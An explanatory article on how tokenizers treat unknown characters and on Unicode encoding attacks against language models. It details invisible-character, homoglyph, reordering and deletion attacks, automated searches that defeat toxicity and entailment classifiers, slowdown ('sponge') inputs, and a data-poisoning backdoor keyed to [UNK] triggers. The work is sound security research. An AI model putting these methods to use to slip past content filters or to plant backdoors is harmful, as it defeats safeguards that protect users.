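# Unknown characters in tokenizers, and why tokenizer fixes may not stop text-encoding attacks

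## What does a tokenizer do with a character it does not know?

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer must first turn text into numbers. It cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. No vocabulary has room for everything people type, so designers have had to decide what a tokenizer does with the rest. For years, tokenizers usually replaced anything outside the vocabulary with a single placeholder, the unknown token, written [UNK].

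The placeholder matters for security because a person sees shapes on a screen, while a model receives numbers that depend on the characters in the computer's memory. Someone can change those characters without changing the shapes. An encoding attack is a change of this kind, made to alter a model's output while a human reader notices little or nothing. In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, a University of Cambridge doctoral thesis, Boucher (2024) described a family of such attacks and argued that better tokenizers would probably not stop them.

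### Characters, bytes and shapes

Nearly all modern text uses Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number called its code point. Boucher counted 143,859 characters in 154 scripts, along with emoji and many control characters that affect layout but are invisible. The Latin letter a has the code point U+0061, while the Cyrillic letter а, which Russian and Ukrainian use, has U+0430.

Computers store these numbers as bytes, usually in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each code point. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte and standard Cyrillic letters take two. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) traces how this difference affects the cost of running models in Cyrillic languages. In hexadecimal, Latin a is the byte 61 and Cyrillic а is the two bytes D0 B0.

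To display text, a program decodes the bytes into code points, looks up the corresponding characters, applies any control characters, and draws a shape from the font for each character that has one. In most fonts the two letters a look identical, so a reader cannot tell from the display which code point is in memory.

### From text to embeddings

Many tokenizers begin with a normalizer, an optional step that cleans up the string, for instance by lowercasing it or converting accented letters to one standard form. Hugging Face, a company whose open-source libraries many developers use to run language models, lists the common normalizers in *Components*. A second step usually splits the string at spaces and punctuation. Then the main algorithm matches the result against the vocabulary.

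The tokenizer for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, turns "Hello world" into two numbers, 15496 and 995. As *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains, the model then uses each number to look up one row in a table of 50,257 rows, one for every token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The attention layers then compute each token's meaning in context by drawing on the tokens before it.

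The spelling is no longer available after the lookup. The number 15496 contains no H or e, so anything the model can do with those letters depends on what training put in the row. All text that maps to [UNK] selects the same row, whether the original was a surname, a chemical formula or an invisible control code.

### How designers dealt with unknown words

Early neural models worked from lists of whole words. *Between words and characters*, a history of tokenization by Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), describes how developers replaced rare words in the training text with the token UNK, then used the same token for any word outside the finished model's list. The paper also describes the problems with this method. UNK is not acceptable in text generated for people. The meaning of a passage may depend on a new word, often a name. And languages that build long words out of many parts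 have too many rare words to discard.

Subword methods largely solved the problem of unknown words by keeping common words whole and building rare ones from fragments, so that "annoyingly" might become "annoying" and "ly". Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* explains the three main algorithms using one toy corpus, in which "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most common adjacent pair. In the toy corpus, "u" is followed by "g" 20 times, more than any other pair, so "ug" becomes the first new token. The second is "un", which appears 16 times. This repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

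WordPiece dates from 2012, and Google later used it for its 2018 model BERT. It also joins pairs, but it scores each pair by dividing the pair's count by the product of the counts of its two parts. The pair u and g scores 20 / (36 × 20), about 0.028, while g and s score 5 / (20 × 5), or 0.05. WordPiece therefore joins g and s, because s rarely occurs except after g.

Unigram instead starts with a large set of candidate fragments. In each round, it measures how much worse the vocabulary would fit the training text without each fragment, then drops the least useful 10 or 20 per cent. When a word can be split in several ways, it picks the most probable split.

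The smallest units in all three are still single characters, and the list of those characters comes from the training text. The first GPT had 478 base tokens, compared with Unicode's 143,859 characters. Unknown words had therefore become rare, but a character missing from the list was still unknown to the tokenizer.

BPE marks only the missing character as unknown, whereas WordPiece marks the whole word. WordPiece finds the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, cuts there, and repeats the search on the remainder. Pieces that continue a word begin with "##". If nothing matches at any point, WordPiece discards the pieces it has already found. In the toy vocabulary of *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, "bum" becomes a single [UNK] because "##m" is missing, even though "b" and "##u" are available. Ács, Lévai and Kornai (2021) saw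 the same contrast in deployed models in *Evaluating Transferability of BERT Models on Uralic Languages*. When one character was missing from the vocabulary, BERT-type tokenizers lost everything between two spaces, whereas XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model with a different tokenizer, lost only that character.

The last step was to use bytes. There are only 256 possible byte values, so a vocabulary can include a token for each, and any text that a computer can store is then a sequence of known tokens. GPT-2 did this by running BPE on bytes instead of characters. Its 50,257 tokens are the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one token that marks the end of a text. Other designs use byte fallback in the strict sense, which means they run BPE or Unigram on characters and keep the 256 byte tokens for characters that have no token of their own.

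The two designs differ in how they merge bytes. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) points out that in the second, the learned merges never touch the reserve bytes, so a character that falls back splits its word as a space would. In byte-level BPE, merges can cross character boundaries. Didenko (2026), in *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE*, found a token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS that consists of the Cyrillic letter о and the first byte of the next Cyrillic letter. For a rare character, the two designs produce much the same result. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives the example of the Hindi letter न, bytes E0 A4 A8, which becomes three tokens when the training text has too little Hindi for the tokenizer to learn to join them. The paper also calls this a "byte-fallback regime", although the tokenizer is byte-level.

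### Which models can still emit [UNK]

All of these methods are still in service in 2026, so the answer depends on the model.

| Method | Models that use it | Can it emit [UNK]? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Older translation systems | Yes | The whole word |
| WordPiece | BERT, DistilBERT, Electra, MobileBERT | Yes | The whole word |
| Unigram | T5, BigBird, Pegasus, XLM-RoBERTa | Yes, unless the builder adds byte fallback | The character |
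| BPE on characters | The first GPT | Yes, unless the builder adds byte fallback | The character |
| BPE on characters with byte fallback | TinyLlama | No | – |
| Byte-level BPE | GPT-2, RoBERTa, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Qwen, Nemotron-3, Aya | No | – |

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) calls BPE the de facto standard, and the models that write text for the public are mostly in the last two rows of the table. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that three Chinese model families, Qwen, MiniCPM and MiniMax, all inherit GPT-2's treatment of bytes. The placeholder survives mainly in BERT and its relatives, smaller models that developers use more to classify and search text than to write it. RoBERTa, a retrained BERT, is an exception. *RoBERTa* (2019) records the switch from BERT's 30,000-piece character vocabulary to 50,000 byte-level pieces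 that can encode any input without unknown tokens.

[UNK] also remains in current tools. Hugging Face's *Models*, the reference page for the company's tokenizer library, lists byte fallback as an option for BPE and Unigram but not for WordPiece. The option is off by default, so a Unigram tokenizer trained today with the standard settings cannot fall back to bytes.

A tokenizer that never emits [UNK] can still handle a language badly. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) compares two models on Odia, an Indian language with its own script. Multilingual BERT produces unknown tokens for Odia, which any developer can count. TinyLlama's rate of unknown tokens is 0.0 per cent, but its tokenizer is designed never to produce them, so the rate is little evidence of how well it handles the language. In fact, 93.6 per cent of the tokens it produces for Odia are fragments with no lexical content.

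### The visualization gap

Many different sequences of stored characters look identical when displayed. Boucher's attacks exploit this "gap between visualization and NLP pipelines", where NLP stands for natural language processing. The thesis includes a string that displays as 123 but contains 100 characters, because 97 zero-width non-joiners follow the digits. The title of the same chapter contains another thousand invisible characters. Some PDF viewers strip these characters out, so whether they reach the reader's copy of the text depends on the software that handles it.

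Boucher calls a change imperceptible if a renderer that follows the standard draws the same text as before, or if the average reader would not notice the difference in common fonts. Four classes of attack meet this definition.

Invisible characters are valid characters that are not visible when displayed. If a zero-width space is inserted between the "e" and the "c" of "technology", the word looks unchanged. But the tokenizer may convert the space to [UNK], and may also split the word into "te" and "chnology".

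Homoglyphs are characters that look like other characters. Boucher gives the example of a search for "dog" in which two of the three letters come from other alphabets. A search engine that compares code points treats this as a different query. If the substitute letter is in the tokenizer's vocabulary, the word becomes a rarer token or a chain of fragments; otherwise it becomes [UNK].

Reordering uses the control characters that Unicode provides for mixing left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, as when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. These characters can make text display in a different order from the one in memory. For example, a reader sees "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321. In Boucher's test, a translation model given this sentence produced French containing 4321.

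Deletion attacks use control characters designed for teletypes and punched tape. After a carriage return, the renderer goes back to the start of the line and writes over it, so "Hello", a carriage return and "Goodbye World" display as "Goodbye World". The tokenizer still processes the "Hello". Deletion attacks are harder to use in practice because most systems drop the deleted text when a user copies and pastes, so the attacker has to submit the raw characters directly.

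The first two classes depend on the font, because a designer can draw Cyrillic а differently from Latin a or give the zero-width space a visible mark. Reordering and deletion depend on how the display software handles control characters, whatever the font.

### One Cyrillic letter in "paypal"

Suppose someone types "paypal" but replaces the first a with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it. The word looks the same on screen, but in memory it grows from six bytes to seven (70 D0 B0 79 70 61 6C), because the two bytes D0 B0 replace the single byte 61. When Boucher tried one such substitution in Google Translate, it returned the Russian word for "father" at the time.

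A word-list tokenizer compares the whole string with its entries. Even if "paypal" is an entry, "pаypal" with a Cyrillic "а" is a different string, so the tokenizer replaces it with [UNK] and the company's name is lost.

With WordPiece, the result depends on whether the vocabulary contains the Cyrillic letter as a continuation piece, "##а". The algorithm tries the full word, then shorter and shorter prefixes, and with an English vocabulary it will probably find no match until it reaches "p". The next piece must start with "##а". If the vocabulary has no such piece, the algorithm discards the "p" and returns [UNK] for the whole word. If it has one, the algorithm goes on to split "ypal" into whatever pieces the vocabulary contains.

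An English BERT does not fall into the first case, judging by tests that Ács and colleagues ran on Erzya, a language of Russia written in Cyrillic. The English model produced [UNK] for 0.0 per cent of Erzya word types. It split words averaging 7.3 letters into an average of 7.2 pieces, almost one per letter, which it could not have done without the most common Cyrillic letters in its vocabulary. Multilingual BERT has them too. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019) counts 13,782 Cyrillic pieces in that model's vocabulary, and each of the 9,997 single characters there appears both as a piece that starts a word and as one that continues it. The Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian BERTs returned [UNK] for 97.5 per cent of Erzya word types, so they almost certainly lack the Cyrillic letter in "pаypal" and would turn the whole word into a single unknown token.

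A tokenizer that can fall back to bytes never returns [UNK] for Cyrillic а. If the letter has its own token, the tokenizer uses it. Otherwise, it emits one token for each of the letter's two bytes, D0 and B0. Didenko shows that GPT-OSS has a token for а with a space in front. That token can't be used in the middle of "pаypal", where no space comes before the letter, so the tokenizer must encode the а as a token without the space, as part of a longer token, or as two bytes. The model then receives a sequence of valid tokens, but it differs from the one that appeared for "paypal" thousands of times in training.

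The same attack therefore produces one [UNK] in some models and a string of unusual fragments in others, and even two BERT models differ in this way. The Google Translate result looks more like the second case, since a model that had lost the entire word would have had no particular basis for outputting "father".

### Boucher's argument

The obvious repair is to leave nothing unknown, either by adding the missing characters to the vocabulary or by using a dictionary-free model, one that takes in bytes or code points directly and has no learned list of word pieces. In the section of the thesis on defences, Boucher gives a short argument that neither will be enough. Set out as premises, it runs:

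1. If the vocabulary lacks the invisible and control characters that the attacks use, the tokenizer turns them into [UNK].
2. [UNK] tokens are likely to degrade the model's attention mechanism, or to harm the context in which it interprets the rest of the input.
3. Adding the characters to the vocabulary, or switching to a dictionary-free embedding, has a similar bad effect, because the resulting tokens differ from those the model commonly met in training.
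4. Reordering works even on a tokenizer that has properly learned every control character, because the other characters still arrive in shuffled order.
5. A complete defence must therefore look beyond the tokenizer.

The first premise is outdated. It is false for every model in the last two rows of the table, and it needs a qualification even for BERT. According to *Class BertTokenizer*, Apache OpenNLP's documentation of a Java version, BERT's reference tokenizer removes control characters before WordPiece starts. It therefore deletes a backspace instead of turning it into [UNK], and the letter the backspace was meant to erase stays in the input.

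The argument still holds, because premises 1 and 2 deal with characters outside the vocabulary and premise 3 deals with characters inside it. Only the second case arises for GPT-OSS or Llama 3, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3 for these models. Boucher gives a reason for that premise but no measurement. The premise is related to the wider problem of under-trained tokens, which a model has seen too rarely to learn much about. Boucher does not entirely oppose the repair, since the thesis later suggests adding invisible characters to the vocabulary for applications that cannot simply delete them.

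Premise 4 alone would be enough for the conclusion, because if one class of attack gets past every possible tokenizer, no tokenizer is a complete defence. Premise 3 supports the stronger claim that much of the damage from the other classes also remains with a larger vocabulary or none at all.

The meaning of "beyond the tokenizer" also depends on what counts as part of the tokenizer. Hugging Face's library includes the normalizer, which could strip invisible characters or replace look-alike letters before the text is matched to the vocabulary. Boucher recommends such measures but does not count them as improvements to the tokenizer. The argument concerns the vocabulary and how text is split to fit it.

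## What does an unknown token do to the rest of the sentence?

An [UNK] erases the word or character it stands for. Boucher's second premise is that it also harms how the model interprets the surrounding text. The way attention is computed makes this harm plausible, but few researchers have measured it, and much of the apparent evidence for it comes from models that probably had no unknown tokens in their input.

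### How attention mixes tokens

BERT, GPT and nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer updates every token with information from other tokens. The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, which determines how much the first token draws on the second. The value is the information it draws. The formula, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues give it in *GlitchProber* (2024), is:

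Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each row of Q, K and V belongs to one token. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores from growing when designers make the vectors longer. The softmax function then turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

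Finally, the layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the next layer. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned pattern of weights.

In BERT, each token's vector can depend on the tokens on both sides of it. In GPT-type models, it can depend only on the token itself and earlier ones, so an unknown token near the end of a prompt doesn't change the vectors before it, though it can still affect the answer.

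The weights add up to 1, so giving weight to one token leaves less for the others. Every extra token takes at least a little, because e^(score) is never zero.

### What an encoding attack changes

The most obvious loss is the word's identity. All unknown words share one embedding, so the model cannot tell them apart. *Generating and Exploiting Large-scale Pseudo Training Data for Zero Pronoun Resolution* (2016) gives an example in which "weather" and "pleasant" are outside the vocabulary, leaving "The [UNK] today is not as [UNK] as the [UNK] of yesterday". Judging by the grammar, the second [UNK] is probably an adjective, but nothing shows that the first and third are the same noun. The paper's solution was to give each distinct unknown word in a document its own numbered placeholder. The model could then match repeated words, but it still lacked their meanings.

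The original string still exists outside the model, and developers of early translation systems used it to repair the output. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, describes a common method. Whenever the system outputs an unknown token, the software replaces it with the source word that has the highest attention weight at that step. Copying the word untranslated works well for names, but the model has still chosen all the other words without access to the missing one.

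An attack can also break a word into unfamiliar pieces. Boucher used an invisible character to split "technology" in the sentence "The technology is there to do it". An English-to-French model translated the altered sentence as "La chnologie de l'environnement est la chnologie de l'environnement à l'environnement". The model evidently treated the fragment "chnology" as a separate word and gave it a French ending. In another example, look-alike letters in "I just can't believe where she was" caused "she" to be translated as "le scribe".

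Tokenizers split rare words all the time without such results. Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content of Contextualized Word*, found that the vectors models compute for split words were often, but not always, worse than those for words in the vocabulary. Ordinary splitting mostly affects rare words, though, and it uses common fragments. An attacker can split even the most common words, at points where no normal text would divide them.

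Inserted characters also add tokens, each of which takes some attention weight. UTF-8 stores a zero-width space, which is invisible, as three bytes, so a tokenizer that falls back to bytes may turn it into three tokens.

The last effect is on the positions of later words. The attention formula contains nothing about word order, so designers have to supply it separately. BERT learned a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding of whichever token is there, so one extra token near the start gives every later word a different position vector. If WordPiece instead replaces a word of five pieces with one [UNK], every later word moves four places closer to the start. Many newer models encode the distance between two tokens instead, so an insertion changes only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of it.

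A small shift in position is probably harmless in itself, because the same words appear in many positions during training. The length limit can matter more, since BERT has only 512 positions and extra tokens can push the end of a long text out of the model's input.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose a model has to decide whether a five-token comment is abusive, and one token is an insult. In this invented example, the insult has an attention score of 3 and the other four tokens score 0 each. Real scores vary between heads and layers. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the insult's attention weight is 20.1 / (20.1 + 4), or about 0.83.

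| Input | Weight on the insult or its [UNK] | Weight on inserted unknowns | Weight on the other four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comment | 0.83 | – | 0.17 |
| Insult becomes [UNK], which scores 1 | 0.40 | – | 0.60 |
| Insult survives beside two inserted unknowns, which score 1 each | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Replacing the insult with [UNK] does much more harm than inserting unknown tokens beside it. After the replacement, the insult's position still gets the most weight, but the value there no longer contains anything about an insult. The rest of the result comes from four words that hardly mattered before. When the insult remains beside two unknown tokens, its weight falls to 0.68 but its value is intact, so the model may well still reach the right answer. With these numbers, it would take six inserted unknown tokens to push the insult's weight below one half.

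The insult's weight depends on how the model scores [UNK]. If the model had learned to score it at −3, two inserted unknowns would leave the insult's weight at 0.83. If [UNK] scored 3, the same as the insult, two of them would cut that weight to 0.31. The formula allows any of these scores, and training determines which one a real model learns, so experiments are needed to find out whether unknown tokens damage their surroundings.

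### The "Bad Characters" experiments

Criminals used invisible characters before researchers tried them on language models. *Fall of Giants* (2021) cites a 2018 case in which the security company Avanan found phishing messages that got past Microsoft's filters because their web addresses contained zero-width characters. The same paper identified 24 characters that could be used this way and studied their effect on machine-learning services. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) then tested all four classes of encoding attack on eight systems, five open-source and three commercial. Boucher later based the relevant chapter of the thesis on this paper.

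In these black-box attacks, the attacker could submit text and observe the output but had no access to the model's internals. An automated search looked for the most damaging changes to each sentence. Depending on the experiment, these were the changes that moved the output furthest from the original, brought it closest to one the attacker wanted, or made the model run longest. The search started with 32 random candidates, each specifying which changes to make and where. In every round it combined existing candidates into new ones and kept a new one if it did at least as well as the one it replaced. It stopped after at most ten rounds, or about 350 queries per sentence.

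The researchers repeated each experiment with limits from 0 to 5 changes. Each change was an invisible character, a look-alike substitution, a reordering, or an extra letter followed by a backspace.

| Task | System | Sentences | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English to French | Facebook's Fairseq | 500 | Quality fell further with each added change |
| Translation | Google Translate and Microsoft Azure | 20 | Quality fell, and attacks made for one service also worked on the other |
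| Toxicity detection | IBM's Toxic Content Classifier | 250 | Performance degraded by up to 75% |
| Toxicity detection | Google's Perspective | 50 | Vulnerable |
| Textual entailment | Facebook's RoBERTa | 500 untargeted, 100 targeted | Targeted attacks up to 80.0% successful |
| Named entity recognition | BERT | 500 | Targeted attacks up to 90.2% successful |
| Sentiment analysis | DistilBERT | 500 | Targeted attacks up to 79.2% successful |

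In the entailment task, a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For the pair "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and "I am beyond proud.", RoBERTa's probability for "contradiction" fell from 99.8 per cent to 0.3 per cent after the search inserted five zero-width spaces. In the toxicity task, the score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8 per cent toxic to 8.2 per cent after five deletions, although a reader would see the same sentence both times.

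In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label in advance and succeeds only if the model outputs that label. The researchers tried every label for each sentence, including the right one, so the baseline for entailment is a success rate of about 33 per cent, even with an attack budget of 0. For sentiment, which has six emotions to choose from, the baseline would be about 17 per cent. The criterion behind the 90.2 per cent for entity recognition was generous, since an attack counted as successful if even one output token had the target label.

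All the figures also describe the best attack the search found for each sentence, so a stray invisible character in ordinary text would usually do less damage. But an attacker does not need much sophistication. Boucher reports that when the team made attacks by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to work, especially on classifiers, which have few possible outputs. Hiding the model's probabilities, so that the attacker could see only the final label, lowered the best success rate on entailment only from 80.0 to 79.6 per cent.

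So few changes could do so much partly because of which words were attacked. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) ran the same kind of search against a BERT classifier that checks claims against evidence. The changes often landed on the words that mattered most to the claim, such as names and main verbs, and they also harmed the step that retrieves evidence. In the worked example, the search would find the word with a weight of 0.83.

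*Bad Characters* also compared its attacks with five older methods that misspell words or replace them with synonyms. When limited to 10 changes, the invisible methods were about as effective as the visible ones. Adding more misspellings makes the text look stranger, but a hundred zero-width spaces are as hard to see as one. The team later used the 500 attacked translation sentences to test a defence that reads text as an image.

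### Slowing a model down

An attacker may also want to slow the system down. Security researchers call inputs that take unusually long to process "sponge examples", and enough of them could make a public service slow or unavailable. Boucher and colleagues ran the same search on the Fairseq translation model, but to maximise running time, again with 500 sentences and up to five changes. They report slowdowns of at least a factor of two, and reordering was the most effective class of change by some measures. Some of the same researchers had previously caused larger slowdowns by inserting Chinese characters into Russian text, but a reader would notice those characters.

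The paper attributes the doubling of the total time to inserted characters giving the model more input to process, but the extra input can hardly account for an increase that large. Attention takes more computation as text gets longer because the number of scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. Going from 20 tokens to 25 raises the number of scores from 400 to 625, an increase of only about half, in one part of the calculation.

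The length of the output is probably a larger factor. A translation model runs again for each token it writes, and attacked sentences often produced long, repetitive translations like the "chnologie" one. One attacked question about a black box in a car was translated as a string of single letters, with "c h a" repeated over and over. If a model keeps writing until it reaches a length limit, a few hidden characters can add far more processing time than it takes to read them.

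Each slow sentence took an average of 420 seconds to find on the researchers' machines, but an attacker would have to find it only once and could then submit it many times.

### Why invisible characters failed on three models

The one exception was that invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier, the BERT entity recogniser or the DistilBERT sentiment model. Boucher and colleagues suggested that the models' training data may have included these characters, or that their tokenizers may have ignored them.

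For the two BERT-type models, the tokenizer's code clearly supports the second explanation. BERT's tokenizer cleans the text before running WordPiece. According to Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, which reproduces the current code of Hugging Face's library, this step deletes all characters that Unicode classes as control, format, private-use or unassigned, except tabs, line feeds and carriage returns, which become spaces. *Bad Characters* used three invisible characters, the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner and the zero-width non-joiner, all of which are format characters. BERT's tokenizer therefore removes them, which rejoins "te" and "chnology" into "technology".

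The Python version that Hugging Face (2018) adapted from Google's original also cleans the text first, which protects against another way to produce [UNK]. WordPiece replaces any unbroken string of more than 100 characters with a single [UNK]. If the cleaning came later, an attacker could push a short word over this limit by padding it with invisible characters.

IBM's classifier behaved as if it had the same protection. But not every version of BERT's tokenizer removes hidden characters without leaving a space. In TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, *text.FastBertNormalizer* replaces control characters with spaces. If it treats the zero-width space as one of them, "technology" reaches the model as two words, "te" and "chnology". Hugging Face's library cleans the text by default, but a developer can switch this off. Two systems that use the same BERT model can therefore respond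 differently to the same hidden character.

Cleaning does much less against the other classes of attack. In a deletion attack, it removes the backspaces but leaves the letters they hid, so "fool" with two hidden letters becomes a six-letter misspelling. Cleaning also removes the control characters that reorder text on screen, which leaves the letters in their scrambled stored order. It does not convert a Cyrillic а to a Latin a.

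These details also change what we can conclude about [UNK] from the experiments. The deletion attacks added ordinary keyboard characters, all of which are in BERT's vocabulary. After the cleaning step removed the backspaces, the BERT models received misspelled words made of known pieces. Reordered English text also consists of known letters. Of the three classes that worked on these models, only look-alike letters could have produced unknown tokens, and only if the letter was missing from the vocabulary.

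RoBERTa is an even clearer case because its tokenizer is byte-level, so the five zero-width spaces that changed its output from 99.8 to 0.3 per cent reached the model as valid tokens. The harm must have come from broken words, extra tokens or shifted positions. This is strong evidence that encoding attacks do not need [UNK], but it supports premise 2 less than the headline figures appear to.

### Has anyone measured the effect on attention?

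*Bad Characters* lists what each class of attack does to the embeddings, then states that the cause of the damage depends on the model. For models with attention, Boucher and colleagues write only that "we expect" tokens surrounded by unknown tokens to be "treated differently". They report changes in output and running time, but no attention weights. The thesis repeats the "we expect" sentence and later adds that unknown tokens are likely to degrade attention, but it presents no new data.

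The closest later measurement concerns glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but which the model handles abnormally. Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and classed the 6,425 it failed to repeat as glitch tokens. They then recorded the model's attention weights for prompts containing these tokens and for an equal number of prompts with normal ones.

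The weights for normal tokens were mostly low and varied smoothly, whereas those for glitch tokens were scattered. The difference was largest in later layers (19 to 31), which suggests that a small disturbance near the input grows as it passes through the model. Qwen and Mistral showed similar differences. In Qwen, weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens and concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral, typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

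This makes Boucher's expectation more credible, because it shows that abnormal tokens and abnormal attention occur together in real models. But it falls well short of testing premise 2. None of the tokens was [UNK], and the test for a glitch was broad enough to include a fifth of the vocabulary. The team also sorted the tokens by whether the model failed on them, so the abnormal attention could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

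In the same study, Zhang and colleagues repaired about half the glitch tokens, on average across five models, by forcing certain internal values back into their normal range. Those values were in the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, after attention has mixed them, so the repair is evidence about that part. The prompts also asked the model to repeat the glitch token itself, whereas premise 2 is about its effect on neighbouring tokens.

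*How Effective is Byte Pair Encoding for Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2022) measured how much attention a translation model gave to words that were absent from its training data and that the tokenizer had split into pieces. Words it translated correctly had received significantly more attention than those it got wrong. In Qwen, by contrast, the glitch tokens came with unusually high weights. The tasks and models are too different to compare directly, but an unfamiliar token evidently does not always shift attention in the same direction. The invented score of 1 in the worked example could be too high for one model and too low for another.

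*Antares-Smaug* (2026), a more recent experiment, helps to separate the effect of broken words from that of extra length, although it measured answers and not attention. It applied 16 kinds of character-level change to the input of three models and counted how many right answers each model lost. One fine-tuned model lost 72 per cent of its right answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, 71 per cent when the text used full-width letters (wider versions of Latin letters with their own code points), and 57 per cent when every letter with a Cyrillic look-alike was replaced by it.

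The changes that did little damage mostly left the tokens unchanged. Replacing only ten per cent of the letters with Cyrillic ones reduced the number of right answers by 5.7 per cent, and a right-to-left override reduced it by 2.6 per cent. Ranking the 16 changes by lost answers gave almost the same order as ranking them by growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for the other two models were 0.95 and 0.93. The harm did not depend on whether a reader could see the change.

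That correlation doesn't establish that extra tokens do the damage by taking up attention. The paper also tested attacks that add harmless boilerplate, which increases the length but leaves every original word intact. Adding 100 words after the text made 17 per cent of the right answers wrong, and adding 300 words made 16 per cent wrong. Putting boilerplate before the text, which shifts the position of everything after it, made 15 per cent wrong.

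Extra tokens and shifted positions do some harm, but much less than the heaviest character-level changes, and tripling the boilerplate did not increase the harm. The correlation most likely arises because words that break apart produce more tokens. Boilerplate is an imperfect substitute for inserted unknowns, since training gives a model far more practice at ignoring irrelevant sentences than at ignoring a zero-width space after every letter. Still, the results agree with the worked example, in which losing the important word mattered more than diluting its weight.

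### [UNK] as a backdoor trigger

An attacker who can influence the training data can give [UNK] a definite meaning to the model, instead of just using it to cause confusion. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that make the finished model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) took toxic comments and replaced a few letters with look-alike characters so that BERT's tokenizer produced [UNK]. They then labelled the comments as harmless and added them to a toxicity classifier's training data.

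With three replaced letters at the start of a comment, the classifier learned the connection from 87 poisoned examples, or 0.3 per cent of the training data, and the attack succeeded 97.91 per cent of the time. The classifier still scored about 95 per cent on ordinary comments, the same as without the backdoor, so a developer who tested it on normal data would have noticed nothing wrong.

Longer triggers worked better. When 3 per cent of the training data was poisoned, replacing one letter at the start of a comment succeeded 83.70 per cent of the time, and replacing four succeeded 99.45 per cent of the time. This may be partly because English BERT's WordPiece vocabulary includes some foreign letters, so a single look-alike will not always produce [UNK]. Each further replacement gives the attacker another chance of using a letter that is not in the vocabulary.

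The experiment shows that [UNK] can serve as a signal, and that its effect on a model depends on what the model learned about it. Because characters missing from the vocabulary share one embedding, an attacker can use a different missing character each time and still produce the same trigger. A user who types a rare symbol in the right place might also set off the backdoor by accident.

Invisible characters would make poorer triggers for BERT than look-alike letters. *BadNL* (2020), an earlier study of backdoors, lists seven characters for hiding a trigger in text: the three zero-width characters from *Bad Characters* and four old control codes. BERT's standard cleaning step deletes all seven, both during training and when someone later tries to use the trigger. It doesn't change the look-alike letters that Li and colleagues used.

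## Does giving every character a token remove the attack?

Developers can get rid of [UNK] by adding the missing characters to the vocabulary or by letting the tokenizer fall back to bytes, as most models that write text for the public already do. Either change would stop the backdoor that Li and colleagues built from working, because different missing characters would no longer share one embedding. For other encoding attacks, the benefit depends on how much of the damage came from [UNK] and on what the model has learned about the tokens that replace it.

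### Attacks that work without [UNK]

The most direct test comes from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of misspellings. It introduces Charmer, an attack that edits a sentence one character at a time until a classifier gets it wrong. Charmer first tries a space at every position, including the gaps between characters, to find the 20 positions where a change disrupts the classifier most. At those positions, it tries deleting the character or putting in each character from a fixed list. It keeps the most disruptive edit and repeats the process, usually for at most ten rounds.

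The list contained only characters that occur in the dataset under attack. On four of the five datasets, no attacked sentence contained an unknown token. The exception was QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Its 233 characters include some that BERT's tokenizer turns into [UNK], such as the Mongolian currency sign.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the Charmer attack on BERT twice using QNLI, once with the characters that produce [UNK] and once without them. Charmer succeeded on 97.68 per cent of sentences both times, and the average number of edits rose only from 1.94 to 1.95 when those characters were removed. The success rate of a faster version, which tries one position per round instead of 20, fell from 94.69 to 94.47 per cent.

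Removing [UNK] could not have made a large difference here, since only 10.76 per cent of the attacked sentences contained it in the first run, and the search could also find other edits. The result is good evidence that an attack can work without [UNK], but it doesn't show that [UNK] is harmless. For comparison, TextBugger, an older attack, introduces unknown tokens on purpose. All the figures are for BERT.

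| Dataset | TextBugger: sentences with [UNK] | TextBugger: success | Charmer: sentences with [UNK] | Charmer: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 28.99% | 68.49% | 0% | 100% |
| QNLI (questions) | 49.93% | 75.77% | 10.76% | 97.68% |
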